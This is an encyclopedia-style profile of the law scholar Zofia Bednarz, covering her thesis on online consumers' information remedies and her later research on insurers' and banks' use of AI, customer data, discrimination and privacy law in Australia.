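# Zofia Bednarz: career and work on automated decisions in finance

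## From consumer e-commerce law in Málaga to AI and finance in Sydney, and back

Zofia Bednarz is a commercial law scholar who studies what happens to consumers when banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess them. She is a senior research fellow at the University of Málaga in Spain, on a Ramón y Cajal fellowship, a competitive five-year award. She was previously a lecturer at the University of Sydney Law School, and she remains an affiliate of ADM+S, the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. Her work on insurers and AI began in Australia. Her doctorate, at Málaga, was about what online shops must tell their customers and what customers can do when they don't.

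Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, including machine learning, to make or shape decisions about people. A bank that runs loan applications through a scoring model is using ADM even if an employee signs off each result. In insurance, the decision is usually about underwriting, which means whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms. An insurer considering a life policy wants to know about the applicant's health, and the applicant normally knows more about it than the insurer does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a contract knows more than the other about something relevant to it. A person who buys a used car, or orders a phone from a website, usually knows less than the seller. Legislators often respond with an information duty, which requires the trader to tell the consumer certain things before they make a contract.

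### The Málaga doctorate

Sydney Law School's *Leader in legal research and education welcomes new academics* (2022) lists her degrees as an LLM from Warsaw and an MA and PhD from Málaga. She has also qualified as a lawyer (*abogada*) in Spain. Juan Ignacio Peinado Gracia and Patricia Márquez Lobillo supervised her doctoral thesis, which she defended on 14 July 2017 before a panel chaired by Agustín Madrid Parra.

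Bednarz wrote her thesis, *Breach of Information Duties in the B2C E-Commerce* (2017), in English. It compares English and Spanish law ("B2C" means business-to-consumer). For the English half, she did a research stay at the University of Bristol under Paula Giliker, and she wrote in her acknowledgements that the study would not have been possible without it.

Her starting point was that online shopping had fallen short of the European institutions' hopes for it, largely because consumers did not trust it. They never meet the seller and cannot handle the goods, and many of their purchases cross a border, so they have only the seller's information to rely on when deciding whether to buy. European law therefore requires online sellers to identify themselves, say where they do business (which helps settle whose law applies and whose courts hear disputes), offer a direct means of contact and describe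 the goods.

Some of these duties are direct, meaning that a statute lists the information the seller must provide. Others are indirect, and a lawyer has to deduce them from rules that set adverse consequences for silence or error. For instance, a ban on misleading commercial practices implies a duty to disclose facts if leaving them out would mislead.

Bednarz did not think such duties should be the only means of protecting consumers, and she argued that they are pointless without an adequate remedy. Public authorities can fine a trader who hides its identity or leaves out an essential term. She accepted that these fines largely serve the internal market. They give nothing to a buyer who relied on the seller's information and now has the wrong goods.

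For that buyer, neither European law nor the two national systems contained a clear list of private remedies, which a consumer can claim from the trader. There were a few exceptions. If a seller fails to tell an online buyer about the right to withdraw from the contract, the 14-day withdrawal period grows by up to 12 months. If the order button does not make clear that clicking it creates an obligation to pay, the order does not bind the consumer. In other cases, the buyer had to look for help in consumer statutes, unfair competition rules or general contract law, and sometimes in several of them.

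She traced part of the difficulty to the lack of a general rule in either system on which information is fundamental and which is secondary. Without one, the remedy could not be matched to the seriousness of the omission. With some exceptions, consumers had to work out for themselves which route suited them best. European legislators had drafted the rules for an active, informed and rational consumer, but choosing correctly between overlapping remedies in consumer law and contract law requires a very well-informed one, and probably legal advice.

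Bednarz compared England with Spain because both were then applying the same European duties on top of very different contract law. English law rests on freedom of contract, treats the parties as adversaries and does not impose a general duty of good faith on them. In Spanish law, good faith governs the parties' dealings even before they contract, and requires them to give each other relevant information. Bednarz used what comparative lawyers call the functional method: she took a failure to inform and asked how each system deals with it, instead of matching rules with similar names. Similar names can mislead, since the Spanish concepts of *error provocado* (induced mistake) and *dolo* (fraud) are related but not equivalent to English misrepresentation. She organised the analysis more along English lines because English law sharply separates false statements from omissions.

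### An example: a phone locked to one network

Buying a phone online illustrates the difference. Suppose a consumer finds that the phone works with only one mobile network. The website may have described it as compatible with every network, or it may not have mentioned compatibility. In either country, a buyer who notices within 14 days can return the phone without giving a reason, so the other remedies matter mainly to people who find out later. The rules below are those in force when she defended the thesis, and both countries have since revised parts of them.

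The false description is the easier case, because buyers in both countries had a reasonable claim, though too many ways of making it. In England, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 made the seller's description of the goods' main characteristics a term of the contract. The buyer could reject the phone within 30 days or ask for a repair or replacement, and if that failed, could get a price reduction or reject the phone then. The Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 added a separate claim for misleading actions, under which a consumer could unwind the contract within 90 days or claim a discount. The buyer could also claim for misrepresentation under the general law. In Spain, the buyer could hold the seller to the description and, because the phone did not conform to the contract, demand repair, replacement, a price reduction or termination. The Civil Code also allowed a buyer to have the contract annulled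 for mistake or *dolo*.

The buyer's case is harder when the seller says nothing, especially in England. A seller who merely keeps quiet generally makes no misrepresentation, and the private claim under the 2008 Regulations covered misleading actions but not misleading omissions. The buyer could argue that a phone with such a lock was not of satisfactory quality or, more directly, that the seller had broken a term of the contract. The regulations that required the seller to describe the goods added a term to every online contract that the seller had complied with them. But they did not specify a remedy for breach of that term, so the buyer had to prove a loss and claim damages under ordinary contract law.

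A Spanish buyer could appeal to good faith. Spain's consumer code required courts to fill gaps in a consumer contract in line with good faith and to the consumer's benefit, expressly including cases where the trader had left out relevant information. Deliberate silence could also amount to *dolo* if good faith had required the seller to speak. If the omission was innocent, the buyer could still argue mistake, but had to show that the mistake was both essential and excusable. Spanish law therefore recognised the wrong more fully, but the protection it gave depended heavily on how a court applied very general concepts. Annulment also undoes the whole sale, which is of limited use to a buyer who wanted a working phone at a lower price.

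In her abstract, Bednarz called the result "a rather chaotic scheme of private redress". She found that the remedies often overlapped in both countries, and that those from general private law were poorly suited to online consumer sales because the economics of the two differ. Suing over a defect of consent may make sense when the purchase is a house or a business, but few people will do it over a phone. She contrasted these general remedies with specific ones such as the right of withdrawal, which has the advantage that the buyer doesn't have to prove anything. She also explored possible improvements to the system of protecting consumers through information.

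She worked from statutes and their preparatory documents, judgments, reform proposals and legal scholarship. These sources support her account of what consumers could claim, but contain much less evidence of how many tried. She limited the thesis to goods bought online and excluded services, so it is not about insurance or banking, although she returns to the imbalance of knowledge it examines in her later work on both.

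### UNSW and the turn to AI

The Spanish legal publisher Marcial Pons published Bednarz's book *Breach of Information Duties in the B2C E-Commerce: A Comparative Perspective* in 2019. She also co-wrote the Spanish volume of the *International Encyclopaedia of Commercial and Economic Law* and co-edited a book in Spanish on the rights of company members, according to the *Contributors* pages of a later collection she edited for Cambridge University Press.

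Her first Australian post was as a postdoctoral research associate at UNSW's Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation in Sydney. By 2021 her publications had moved towards AI. That year she published *La Inteligencia Artificial responsable para el sector financiero* (responsible AI for the financial sector) in a Spanish journal of securities market law (Bednarz, 2021). She noted that financial firms were adopting AI quickly because it promised better results at much lower cost, which could also benefit their customers, and she began her analysis with the risks to consumers.

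Bednarz faced a different problem when she turned from online shops to financial firms. An online seller knows more than its customers about the goods. A lender or insurer also knows more about its product, but with enough data and a suitable model it may learn things about its customers that they do not realise it knows. Requiring it to describe the product does little to address this. Bednarz went on to study, with Kayleen Manwaring, what insurers may do with data about their customers.

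### The Sydney lectureship and ADM+S

On 29 March 2022, Sydney Law School announced seven new academics, including Bednarz, who joined as a lecturer in commercial and corporate law. In the announcement, she said she researches what AI tools in the financial services industry mean for consumers, and whether the law can adequately address harms from conduct that the technologies "enable or incentivize". For example, a firm that can profit from detailed data about its customers has an incentive to collect more of it, even if no one intends to harm them.

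At Sydney she was also an associate investigator of ADM+S. The centre brings together almost one hundred researchers from eight Australian universities, according to Sydney Law School's *Automated Decision-Making and Society*, and the law school hosts one of its local branches, called nodes. Researchers at the Sydney node study how automated decisions are changing public and private institutions, and how law and regulation could improve those decisions. They work with outside partners such as the Gradient Institute to inform policy and practice. Sydney Law School says automated decision-making has made essential services more personal, but could also discriminate against disadvantaged communities, increase inequality and reduce economic security.

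Lending and insurance fit this programme well, since both involve private decisions that can deny people something they need. While in Australia, Bednarz worked with Kimberlee Weatherall and Chris Dolman on consumer protection rules that encourage firms to collect more data. She also edited the Cambridge collection with Monika Zalnieriute, and in it she discussed how law helps financial firms keep automated decisions secret.

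She also took part in law reform consultations and spoke to the media. On 16 August 2023 she appeared at *Let's Talk About Corporations*, a public University of Sydney seminar on AI risks for financial companies and their directors, alongside Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia and Susan Bennett, a specialist in information governance. The panel discussed the legal and ethical risks companies may run when they use machine learning to offer personalised products. In its notice for the event, the university still listed her as a lecturer and an associate investigator of ADM+S.

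### Return to Málaga

On 18 May 2022, seven weeks after the announcement in Sydney, the Universidad de Málaga (2022) selected Bednarz as a *profesora ayudante doctora*, an assistant professor with a doctorate, in commercial law. The post was in the department where she had written her thesis, and the university had opened the competition for it in October 2021. Fifteen months after her selection, she was still teaching in Sydney.

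Her current position at Málaga comes from a different scheme, the Ramón y Cajal fellowships, which are meant to bring researchers with outstanding records, Spanish or foreign, into Spanish institutions. According to RyCUMA's *Investigadores Ramón y Cajal*, a site for the fellows at Málaga, the grant helps a university employ the researcher for five years, and the scheme provides for permanent posts afterwards. Evaluators review each fellow's work in the second and fourth years. The money comes through Spain's State Research Agency, with co-financing from the European Union. In one batch of awards under the 2023 call, each host institution received 251,800 euros per researcher (Agencia Estatal de Investigación, 2024).

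Under the fellowship she leads a project on new technologies, data protection and consumer protection in financial services, according to her ADM+S profile, *Dr Zofia Bednarz*. Her page on the University of Alicante's research portal, Observatorio Científico's *Zofia Bednarz*, also lists her in a research group called Blockchain for Enterprises. ADM+S says she is currently studying whether the rules that govern licensed financial firms can prevent the harm that AI and ADM may do to consumers. Her research covers the collection and use of data, the risk that firms will discriminate against or exclude some customers, and the opacity of automated decisions, which can prevent consumers, regulators or even the firm itself from seeing how a decision was made.

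## What insurers may do with data about their customers

At UNSW, Bednarz began writing about insurance with Kayleen Manwaring, a senior lecturer in law there and a member of the university's Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation. In *Keeping the (Good) Faith* (2021), they asked whether Australian insurance law adequately protects consumers from discrimination, exclusion from cover and unfair prices when insurers use machine learning in underwriting. They assumed that the insurer had obtained the data lawfully, for instance from customers who shared it in return for a discount, and left privacy law for another article a year later.

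### Customers as lists of numbers

In 2017, researchers at the department store company Sears designed a model that turns a customer's shopping history into a list of numbers, which a shop can use to recommend products. The list might have 200 entries, none of which stands for anything recognisable, such as age or income.

A data broker could sell such lists to an insurer for use in its own pricing model. Bednarz and Manwaring noted that the broker would have a commercial reason to disclose as little as possible about how it made them. The insurer might trace how one of the numbers affected a price without learning what the number meant. The list as a whole could encode the customer's race, sex or religion, and Bednarz and Manwaring thought neither the insurer nor the customer could know or show whether it did.

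Deleting sex from the data does not solve the problem. Suppose women defaulted on loans more often than men. A model trained without data on sex would tend to rely on things that vary with sex, such as clothes purchases, Facebook likes or Netflix choices, because they improve its predictions. Deletion can even make matters worse, because the firm then cannot measure whether it treats men and women differently.

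Bednarz and Manwaring probably went too far in writing that an insurer cannot know what a list of numbers encodes. An insurer with reliable records of its customers' sex could test whether the numbers predict sex, without interpreting any single number. But insurers may have no good way to get the records needed to run the same test for race or religion.

Software can also generate explanations of individual decisions. An insurer might tell a driver that their premium would have been half as much if they had driven 10,000 kilometres less that year. Bednarz and Manwaring cited a 2020 study which found that such explanations may reflect spurious correlations, do not identify causes, and often require an expert to interpret them.

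Their example of how hard it is to recognise discrimination from outside was the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in the United States in August 2019. Some married couples applied separately, compared results and alleged that the husbands had received much higher credit limits. It took an investigation by the New York State Department of Financial Services, concluded in March 2021, to establish that there had been no discrimination. The differences came from each applicant's credit score, income, debts, missed payments and other credit history.

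### The insurers' exemption

Australian federal law prohibits discrimination based on age, disability, sex and race. Insurers have a partial exemption for age, disability and sex, but not for race. To use it, they must satisfy one of two tests.

Under the data limb, the insurer must base the different treatment on actuarial or statistical data that it is reasonable to rely on. The treatment must also be reasonable in light of the data and any other relevant factors. The no-data limb applies only if no such data exist and the insurer cannot reasonably obtain any. The insurer may then rely on other relevant factors alone, such as medical opinion, actuarial advice or the customer's particular circumstances. The no-data limb does not apply to different treatment based on sex.

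A model can satisfy the data limb if it applies statistics the insurer already knows. For example, software might search an applicant's social media accounts for signs of smoking or paragliding. Models that find their own patterns satisfy this limb less easily. In *Ingram v QBE* (2015), a Victorian tribunal required the insurer to show that it had known and applied the relevant evidence when it made the decision. An insurer with an opaque model may not know which patterns produced a price, so Bednarz and Manwaring concluded that it would not be applying known data.

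The no-data limb doesn't help insurers much either. An insurer must first establish that relevant data were unavailable, which is difficult when its model uses enormous amounts of data. Bednarz and Manwaring thought the insurer would still have to identify the correlation the model uses, such as a link between driving style and accidents. The insurer might answer that its model's success in predicting past claims is statistical data. Even then, it would have to show that the treatment was reasonable, and courts consider whether a less discriminatory option was available.

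Their example of depression and car insurance shows why this can be difficult. Suppose a model quotes higher prices, on average, to people with depression. This may be because the model sets prices by accident history and more of them have had accidents. In that case, a driver with depression and a clean record pays the same as any other driver with a clean record, and less than a healthy driver with several accidents. The insurer can show this by comparing drivers with similar records.

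Now suppose that depression predicts claims even among drivers with the same accident history. An insurer whose model uses this link charges people more because of a disability, and would have to show that doing so is reasonable. Both models could produce the same average difference in price, so a customer could not tell them apart. The example also gives insurers an argument for collecting more data, since a model without accident histories might use depression as a substitute for them.

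Insurers have discriminated unlawfully without using machine learning. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission spent eight months investigating three travel insurers that made up almost 40% of the Australian industry. According to Bednarz and Manwaring, it found over 365,000 policies that unlawfully discriminated against people with mental health conditions. The tribunal in *Ingram* had already held blanket exclusions for mental illness unlawful. The inquiry is evidence of poor compliance, not of biased software. But customers and regulators can at least read a blanket exclusion in the policy, whereas they may have no way to see discrimination in a price set by an opaque model.

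Bednarz and Manwaring cited a 2019 circular from New York's financial regulator as a possible model. It required life insurers that use external data to explain the rationale for their underwriting decisions. An insurer could not justify a vague explanation by saying that the algorithm belonged to an outside vendor. Bednarz and Manwaring expected such a rule to limit insurers to data with a causal influence on risk. That may be optimistic, because an insurer can explain a correlation without showing that it is causal.

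### What customers must tell the insurer

Insurance law traditionally assumed that the customer knew more about the risk than the insurer did. In *Carter v Boehm*, an English case of 1766, Lord Mansfield reasoned that usually only the insured knows the facts that determine the risk, so the insurer has to trust what the insured says. Australian consumers therefore had a duty to disclose anything that they knew, or that a reasonable person would have known, to be relevant to the insurer's decision, even if the insurer had not asked about it.

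An insurer with data on an applicant's shopping, driving and exercise may not need to ask questions. Bednarz and Manwaring argued that this undermines the reason for the duty, and that insurers could also use the data to look for grounds to refuse claims. They drew on the royal commission into misconduct in Australian banking, superannuation and financial services, which reported in February 2019. One of its case studies concerned a customer of the life insurer TAL who was diagnosed with cancer shortly after buying income protection insurance. TAL looked for undisclosed earlier symptoms that might let it avoid the contract. The commission heard that TAL's reviews could amount to a "fishing expedition" that also gathered irrelevant material.

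On the commission's recommendation, Parliament replaced the duty of disclosure for consumers. For contracts made, renewed or varied since 5 October 2021, consumers must instead take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation, so it is up to the insurer to ask the right questions. The commission had not considered machine learning, but Bednarz and Manwaring welcomed the change as suited to a market in which the insurer may know more than the customer. Bednarz later had doubts about the change.

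The reform left open what it means for an insurer to know something. Bednarz and Manwaring argued that an insurer should not be able to refuse a claim because the customer wrongly described a risk that the insurer's data already revealed. The Insurance Contracts Act 1984 partly achieves this, since an insurer has no remedy for a misrepresentation if it would have made the contract on the same terms anyway. But courts have held that an insurer does not automatically know everything in its paper files. Bednarz and Manwaring thought this reasoning should carry less weight for insurers with digital systems. Predictions are harder to classify as knowledge. For example, an insurer does not obviously know that an applicant smokes if its model estimates a 70% chance that they do.

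### Reasons and utmost good faith

If an insurer refuses a customer or offers worse terms than usual, the customer can request written reasons under section 75 of the Act. The customer has to know to ask, and the section does not specify how detailed the reasons must be. The industry's General Insurance Code of Practice adds a right to see the information the insurer relied on, unless the insurer has reasonable grounds to refuse. Neither the section nor the code requires insurers to explain plainly which facts raised the price and how. Bednarz and Manwaring thought insurers should have to do this, partly because customers could then change what they do to get a better deal.

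They also considered the duty of utmost good faith, which section 13 implies into insurance contracts and which requires both parties to deal honestly and fairly. Courts have held that the duty may require an insurer to follow commercial standards of decency and fairness and to have due regard to the customer's interests, though the insurer need not put them before its own. Bednarz and Manwaring argued that an insurer should at least tell customers what it has discovered by analysing their data and how that could affect a claim. They also thought that an insurer could breach the duty by knowingly using an unexplainable model without trying to control its bias.

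Bednarz and Manwaring acknowledged that the case law on disclosure contradicted their position. In *Kelly v New Zealand Insurance*, the insurer knew that a customer's house contained antiques and other expensive items. It accepted a higher premium without explaining what would happen if he did not provide a list of them. The court found no breach. Bednarz and Manwaring argued that courts should set a higher standard now that insurers can learn much more about their customers.

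The available remedies are also limited. A customer can claim damages for breach of the duty because it is a term of the contract, but an applicant the insurer turned away has no contract, so cannot. People who represent themselves before the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) are unlikely to know how to argue a duty this vague. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can seek civil penalties, and insurers must report significant breaches to it. Penalties and reports both depend on someone noticing the breach. Bednarz had found a similar gap between duties and remedies in her thesis on online shopping.

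Bednarz and Manwaring concluded that some of the existing rules on insurers' use of AI appeared adequate against the worst abuses, but that the royal commission had found serious and systemic failures to comply with them. They supported the commission's call for ASIC to intervene more. They also recommended enforceable codes of conduct, drawn up with industry, regulators and consumers, and said that any new rules must deal with unexplainable decisions. They warned that insurers would resist regulation more strongly once they had invested heavily in the technology.

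### Extrinsic data and privacy law

In *Hidden depths*, Bednarz and Manwaring (2022) examined how insurers might get extrinsic data, meaning data about a consumer that comes from somewhere other than the consumer's own answers. Their definition emphasised that consumers do not expect insurers to collect such data and use them for underwriting. The University of Sydney's *Is your insurance company watching you online and is it legal?* (2022) lists the sources they considered, which include loyalty schemes, social media, browsing history, fitness trackers, devices in cars and transaction records. A grocery history alone could reveal someone's diet, household size and perhaps health conditions.

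They found that privacy law did little to stop this. People who join a loyalty scheme or a social media platform usually agree to a broad privacy policy and then have no real control over how firms combine and use their data. Bednarz said the law at the time allowed insurers to collect and use the data. She and Manwaring saw no effective constraint, apart from discrimination law, on using the data to set prices.

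The solutions they surveyed included banning external data altogether, allowing only specified factors, and making insurers explain their models. They also suggested limiting the collection and use of personal information to what consumers would reasonably expect. Such a limit might not cover data without names attached. Bednarz, Lewis and Sadowski examined that problem in *'It's not personal, it's strictly business'* through Vitality, a scheme that links insurance to a wellness programme and tracks exercise through apps and wearable devices. They found that the rules for de-identified data were limited, although its use affects both individuals and society.

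On 20 June 2022, Bednarz, Manwaring and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at Sydney, presented the argument to a general audience in *Insurance firms can skim your online data to price your insurance*. The article began with a finding from Jerry, an American insurance broker, which had analysed the driving of about 20,000 people and concluded that Android users were safer drivers than iPhone users. The three authors asked what would stop an insurer from using such a finding to set prices.

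UNSW's version of the commentary, *How insurers skim your personal online data to price insurance*, also warns that people who cannot or will not share their data may pay more than a fair price, even if they are low-risk. It says Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets people direct banks to pass on their data, could add to the pressure to share. It calls for urgent reform of privacy law.

### The case for personalised pricing

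Customers can gain from more precise prices. If an insurer can distinguish careful drivers from reckless ones, the careful drivers no longer subsidise the others, and everyone has a reason to drive better. Bednarz and Manwaring accepted that many customers might pay less, and that restrictive regulation might hold back useful technology. They were concerned about people who would pay more, or find no insurer at all, because of risks they cannot change.

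Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, 2020) considered insurers searching social media for signs of fraud. Many people would find this invasive, but if it worked, it could reduce false claims and lower premiums for the vast majority of honest customers. The centre urged the industry to agree on common principles with others rather than decide alone.

Bednarz and Manwaring agreed with Australian actuaries' earlier point that indirect discrimination is not unique to machine learning. Almost any way of sorting customers disadvantages some group, so in their view the legal question is when that is unreasonable. The Insurance Council of Australia did not immediately respond when Crikey asked about insurers' use of such data.

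### What regulators and researchers have found since

In 2021, Bednarz and Manwaring could not confirm that insurers were using these tools on a large scale. They had some evidence from abroad, including British insurers' admissions in 2016 that they used machine learning to price motor and home insurance. In Australia, Woolworths and Qantas were offering insurance discounts linked to their rewards schemes. Bednarz told Crikey it was safe to assume that Australian insurers were watching their foreign counterparts and either investigating new sources of data or already using them.

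In August 2026, Fei Huang, an associate professor at UNSW, wrote in *Insurers have a lot of data about us* that some insurers use data on how often customers pay, how long they have held a policy and how likely they are to switch. Data firms can also supply information from web browsing and social media, often in de-identified or aggregated form. Huang cited guidance from the Human Rights Commission and the Actuaries Institute that removing a protected attribute from a dataset is not enough, since other data may act as a proxy for it.

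The best-documented case of extrinsic data reaching insurers involves General Motors in the United States. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission took action against the company, alleging that it had sold data on drivers' location and habits, such as hard braking, without adequate consent. A newspaper investigation had already found that some of the data reached insurers. As Huang reported, a 2026 settlement banned the company from sharing such data with consumer reporting agencies for five years.

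Australian findings mostly concern what insurers tell their customers. ASIC reviewed five motor insurers in 2026 and found that none explained in quotes and renewal documents which key factors affected the premium or why it had changed since the previous year. *Home insurers fail to explain renewal price rises, CHOICE and FRLC find* (Libatique, 2026) reported a similar result for home insurance. The two consumer organisations reviewed 52 renewal notices, and none adequately explained a price increase. One customer would have paid less for the same cover by signing up as a new customer. These reviews support the complaint about secrecy, but they do not show whether the insurers used machine learning or a simple table.

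### The ban on genetic tests

Australia has done more to limit insurers' use of genetic test results than their use of other customer data. Bednarz and Manwaring used genetic testing in 2021 to illustrate how an insurer can know too much. Studies had found that some life insurers ignored treatment that lowered a customer's risk, and that people avoided tests for fear of losing access to cover. The industry adopted a voluntary moratorium in 2019, but insurers could still ask for results on larger policies, such as those with more than $500,000 of death cover. In 2023, researchers at Monash University found the moratorium inadequate.

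Parliament passed a genetic testing ban for life insurers on 1 April 2026, with the support of the insurers' association, and the ban took effect on 8 October. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, reported that ASIC is enforcing it, with penalties of up to $1.65 million, and that AFCA hears complaints.

Life insurers may not solicit genetic test information or use it in underwriting, even if it makes no difference to the outcome. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that an insurer remains liable if it outsources the work, and that asking for a customer's full medical records can count as soliciting. Customers do not breach their duty to the insurer merely by withholding genetic test information. Insurers can still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed. They can also use test results that a customer volunteers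 with written consent, if this does not disadvantage anyone the policy covers or benefits.

*The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, advises insurers to remove direct and indirect reliance on test results from their pricing assumptions and risk models, including any hidden in automated tools or older systems. This may be hard for an insurer that cannot tell what its model encodes. The ban also applies only to information connected to genetic testing. If a model predicted from someone's shopping that they were likely to develop a hereditary disease, the prediction would not obviously be information about a genetic test, and the insurer might still be free to use it.

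## Consumer protection rules that encourage firms to collect more data

In her thesis, Bednarz doubted that giving consumers information was enough to protect them. An Australian inquiry into the financial system reached a similar view in 2014 and recommended making firms more responsible for who buys their products. The resulting rules took effect on 5 October 2021, the same day as the insurance disclosure reform. In *There and back again*, a 2022 article, Bednarz asked whether the rules might backfire. A firm that has to check whether a product suits its customers has a reason to profile them, which means analysing data about them to sort them or predict their behaviour.

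A firm that issues a financial product must publish a target market determination, a document stating which class of consumers the product is meant for. If the firm cannot identify such a class, it cannot offer the product. The issuer and any distributor, such as a bank selling another company's insurance, must take reasonable steps to keep sales within the target market. A sale to someone outside that market does not automatically break the rules.

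ASIC's *Product design and distribution obligations* (2020) sets out what the corporate regulator expects. Distributors may use what they already know about a customer, including income and employment status. They may also draw inferences from a postcode, or analyse what earlier buyers had in common. Checking existing records in this way does not count as personal advice, which carries stricter duties, so firms have one less reason to avoid it.

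Bednarz saw a conflict with privacy law, which also exists to protect consumers. Bednarz and Weatherall (2022) later wrote in *Submission on the Interim Report B* that firms collected these records for other purposes, such as serving existing clients, and that privacy law may not let them use the records for this purpose.

### An example: insurance for loan repayments

Suppose a bank sells insurance that covers loan repayments if the customer loses their job. The target market is employed people. A customer applies through the bank's app, but her salary stopped arriving in her account four months ago and she now receives unemployment benefits.

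ASIC's guide gives a very similar example, in which a product is only for employed people and the distributor's records indicate that a customer is unemployed. Selling the product to that customer would breach the duty to take reasonable steps. The bank cannot safely ignore its records, because ASIC expects distributors to try to avoid a sale when they know, or should know, that the product is unsuitable.

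The records could be misleading, because the customer may have started a new job last week or have her salary paid into an account at another bank. ASIC tells distributors to consider how old their information is and whether to ask for more. The bank could therefore ask her whether she has a job, and end the application if she does not.

Under privacy law, by contrast, checking her transactions for an insurance sale is a secondary use, because the bank collected them to run her account. The Privacy Act allows this with her consent, which may be implied, or without it if the new purpose is related to the original one and she would reasonably expect the use. Without consent, the two purposes must be directly related if the information is sensitive, such as health data. Some customers would expect their bank to notice that their salary had stopped, but fewer would expect it to search years of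 their spending.

Bednarz also considered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires firms to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Bednarz, Dolman and Weatherall (2022) pointed out in *Insurance Underwriting in an Open Data Era*, a paper for a conference of actuaries, that the GDPR also limits personal data to what is "necessary" for the purpose. A European bank in this example would struggle to justify searching the customer's transactions if asking her one question would be enough. The Australian rule on secondary use depends more on what the customer would expect, which the bank can influence through its privacy policy.

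The conflict may be less severe because the Privacy Act also allows a firm to use information for a new purpose if an Australian law requires or authorises it. A bank could argue that its duty to take reasonable steps requires or authorises such use, although the argument is weaker if asking the customer a question would be enough. If the argument succeeds, the bank's duties no longer conflict, but the customer loses some protection against profiling, so Bednarz's concern about consumers would remain.

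### Whether the guide requires profiling

Bednarz and Weatherall wrote that ASIC's guide "invites or even requires" firms to use information they already hold. In an argument about secrecy in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* (2023), Bednarz and Przhedetsky went further and wrote that financial law "actually mandates" profiling.

The guide supports the more cautious claim. ASIC wrote that the duty will sometimes require distributors to collect or review consumer data. ASIC expects insurers renewing policies to analyse information they hold or can reasonably get, and to consider whether to gather more. For instance, an insurer might find that many customers no longer need comprehensive cover once their cars reach a certain age.

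But this analysis can concern a whole class of customers. ASIC said the rules are not a suitability test of each person's circumstances, and offered screening questions as an alternative to data analysis. When it released the guide, ASIC (2020) called it principles-based and said firms had to set their own boundaries. A bank must therefore respond to a record that clearly rules a customer out, but it does not have to profile every applicant in detail.

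Bednarz's argument is more persuasive as a claim about firms' incentives than as a claim about what they have done. Analysing existing data costs a bank little and gives it evidence of compliance if ASIC investigates. Neither the guide nor the submission shows how many firms have responded by profiling customers more closely. Bednarz analysed the guide's first edition, and ASIC (2024) issued the current version in September 2024.

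### Bank data in place of a questionnaire

The Consumer Data Right (CDR), which lets customers direct firms to share their data, began with open banking in 2020. One of its aims is to help people find better deals. Bednarz, Dolman and Weatherall examined what would happen if insurers used the CDR to assess applicants.

The questions in an insurance questionnaire must be easy to understand and few enough that applicants don't give up. The questionnaire also shows applicants what the insurer wants to know. Someone applying for income protection can see why the insurer asks what they earn.

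If the applicant instead transfers several years of bank transactions, they may not know which ones matter. Bednarz and colleagues thought it might be enough for the insurer to say it would use the data for pricing and underwriting. The insurer could also misread the data, for example by taking frequent hospital payments as a sign of poor health when the applicant is paying a parent's bills.

Sharing data through the CDR is meant to be voluntary, but Bednarz and colleagues doubted that it would stay voluntary in insurance. Applicants who type in their own answers may worry that a mistake will breach their duty of reasonable care and cost them a claim. Bednarz and colleagues asked whether refusing to share data automatically could itself count as a lack of care. Applicants might also hesitate to correct bank data that looked wrong, in case they were mistaken.

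It would be odd for a court to find someone careless for declining a voluntary scheme. The law considers all the relevant circumstances, and a careful person may have good reasons for keeping their bank records private. But applicants may feel pressure to share their data whatever a court would decide. Insurers often refuse to give a quote until applicants answer every question, and the law does not stop them charging more to people who withhold data.

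### Her changed view of the disclosure reform

The disclosure reform that Bednarz and Manwaring welcomed in 2021 also repealed an older protection for people buying certain policies, such as motor and travel insurance. The protection had required insurers to ask these customers specific and relevant questions, not catch-all ones. Bednarz and Manwaring mentioned the repeal only in a footnote.

By May 2022, the repeal had become central to her argument. The government had reasoned that insurers would still avoid broad questions, because the law expects less care from a consumer when a question is hard to answer. Bednarz and colleagues replied that this deterrent does not work for CDR requests, because an insurer could ask for every transaction from the past several years and the applicant could agree with a few clicks.

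Bednarz no longer expected the reform to make insurers ask the right questions. Combined with the Consumer Data Right, the reform could let them collect data in bulk and decide afterwards what was relevant. She did not, however, call for the old duty of disclosure to return.

### Who pays when others share their data

Bednarz and colleagues used a simple model to show that data sharing can also affect people who do not take part. Half of an insurer's customers are high-risk, with expected claims of $120 each, and the other half are low-risk, with expected claims of $80. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so everyone initially pays $100. The model leaves out the insurer's expenses and profits.

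CDR data then reveal each person's risk perfectly. But 5% of customers have no data, perhaps because they recently migrated or left prison, or are fleeing domestic violence. Another 10% have data but lack the skills or access to share them. In each group, half the customers are high-risk and half are low-risk.

Low-risk customers who can share their data do so and pay $80. High-risk customers have no reason to share theirs. The insurer is left with a group that includes all the high-risk customers, who make up 50% of the population, and the low-risk customers who cannot share, who make up 7.5%. Their average expected claim is:

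(50 × $120 + 7.5 × $80) ÷ 57.5 = $114.78

Low-risk customers without usable data now pay $14.78 more, though their risk has not changed. High-risk customers also pay more, but still less than their expected claims. The price for people without usable data rises further as more people become able to share theirs. If only 5% of the population could not share, instead of 15%, it would rise to about $118.

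Making data sharing compulsory would not easily solve this. If insurers exempted people without data, high-risk customers could falsely claim to have none. Without an exemption, some people would be unable to buy insurance.

The model assumes that customers know their risk or shop around until they find the best price, so it shows a mechanism but does not predict actual premiums. Bednarz and colleagues doubted that the duty of utmost good faith would prevent the outcome, because each insurer could show that its prices matched its expected claims. Competition could produce the same result even if no insurer behaved unfairly, because low-risk customers would move to insurers that used their data.

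### The data minimisation rules

The CDR's privacy rules are stricter than those in the Privacy Act. Under the 2022 version, as Bednarz and colleagues described it, consent had to be express, specific to a purpose, limited in time and easy to withdraw. Firms could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide what the customer had requested, or for other uses the customer had agreed to. These rules give consumers better protection against the problem described in *There and back again*, because firms could not rely on implied consent to use the data for other purposes.

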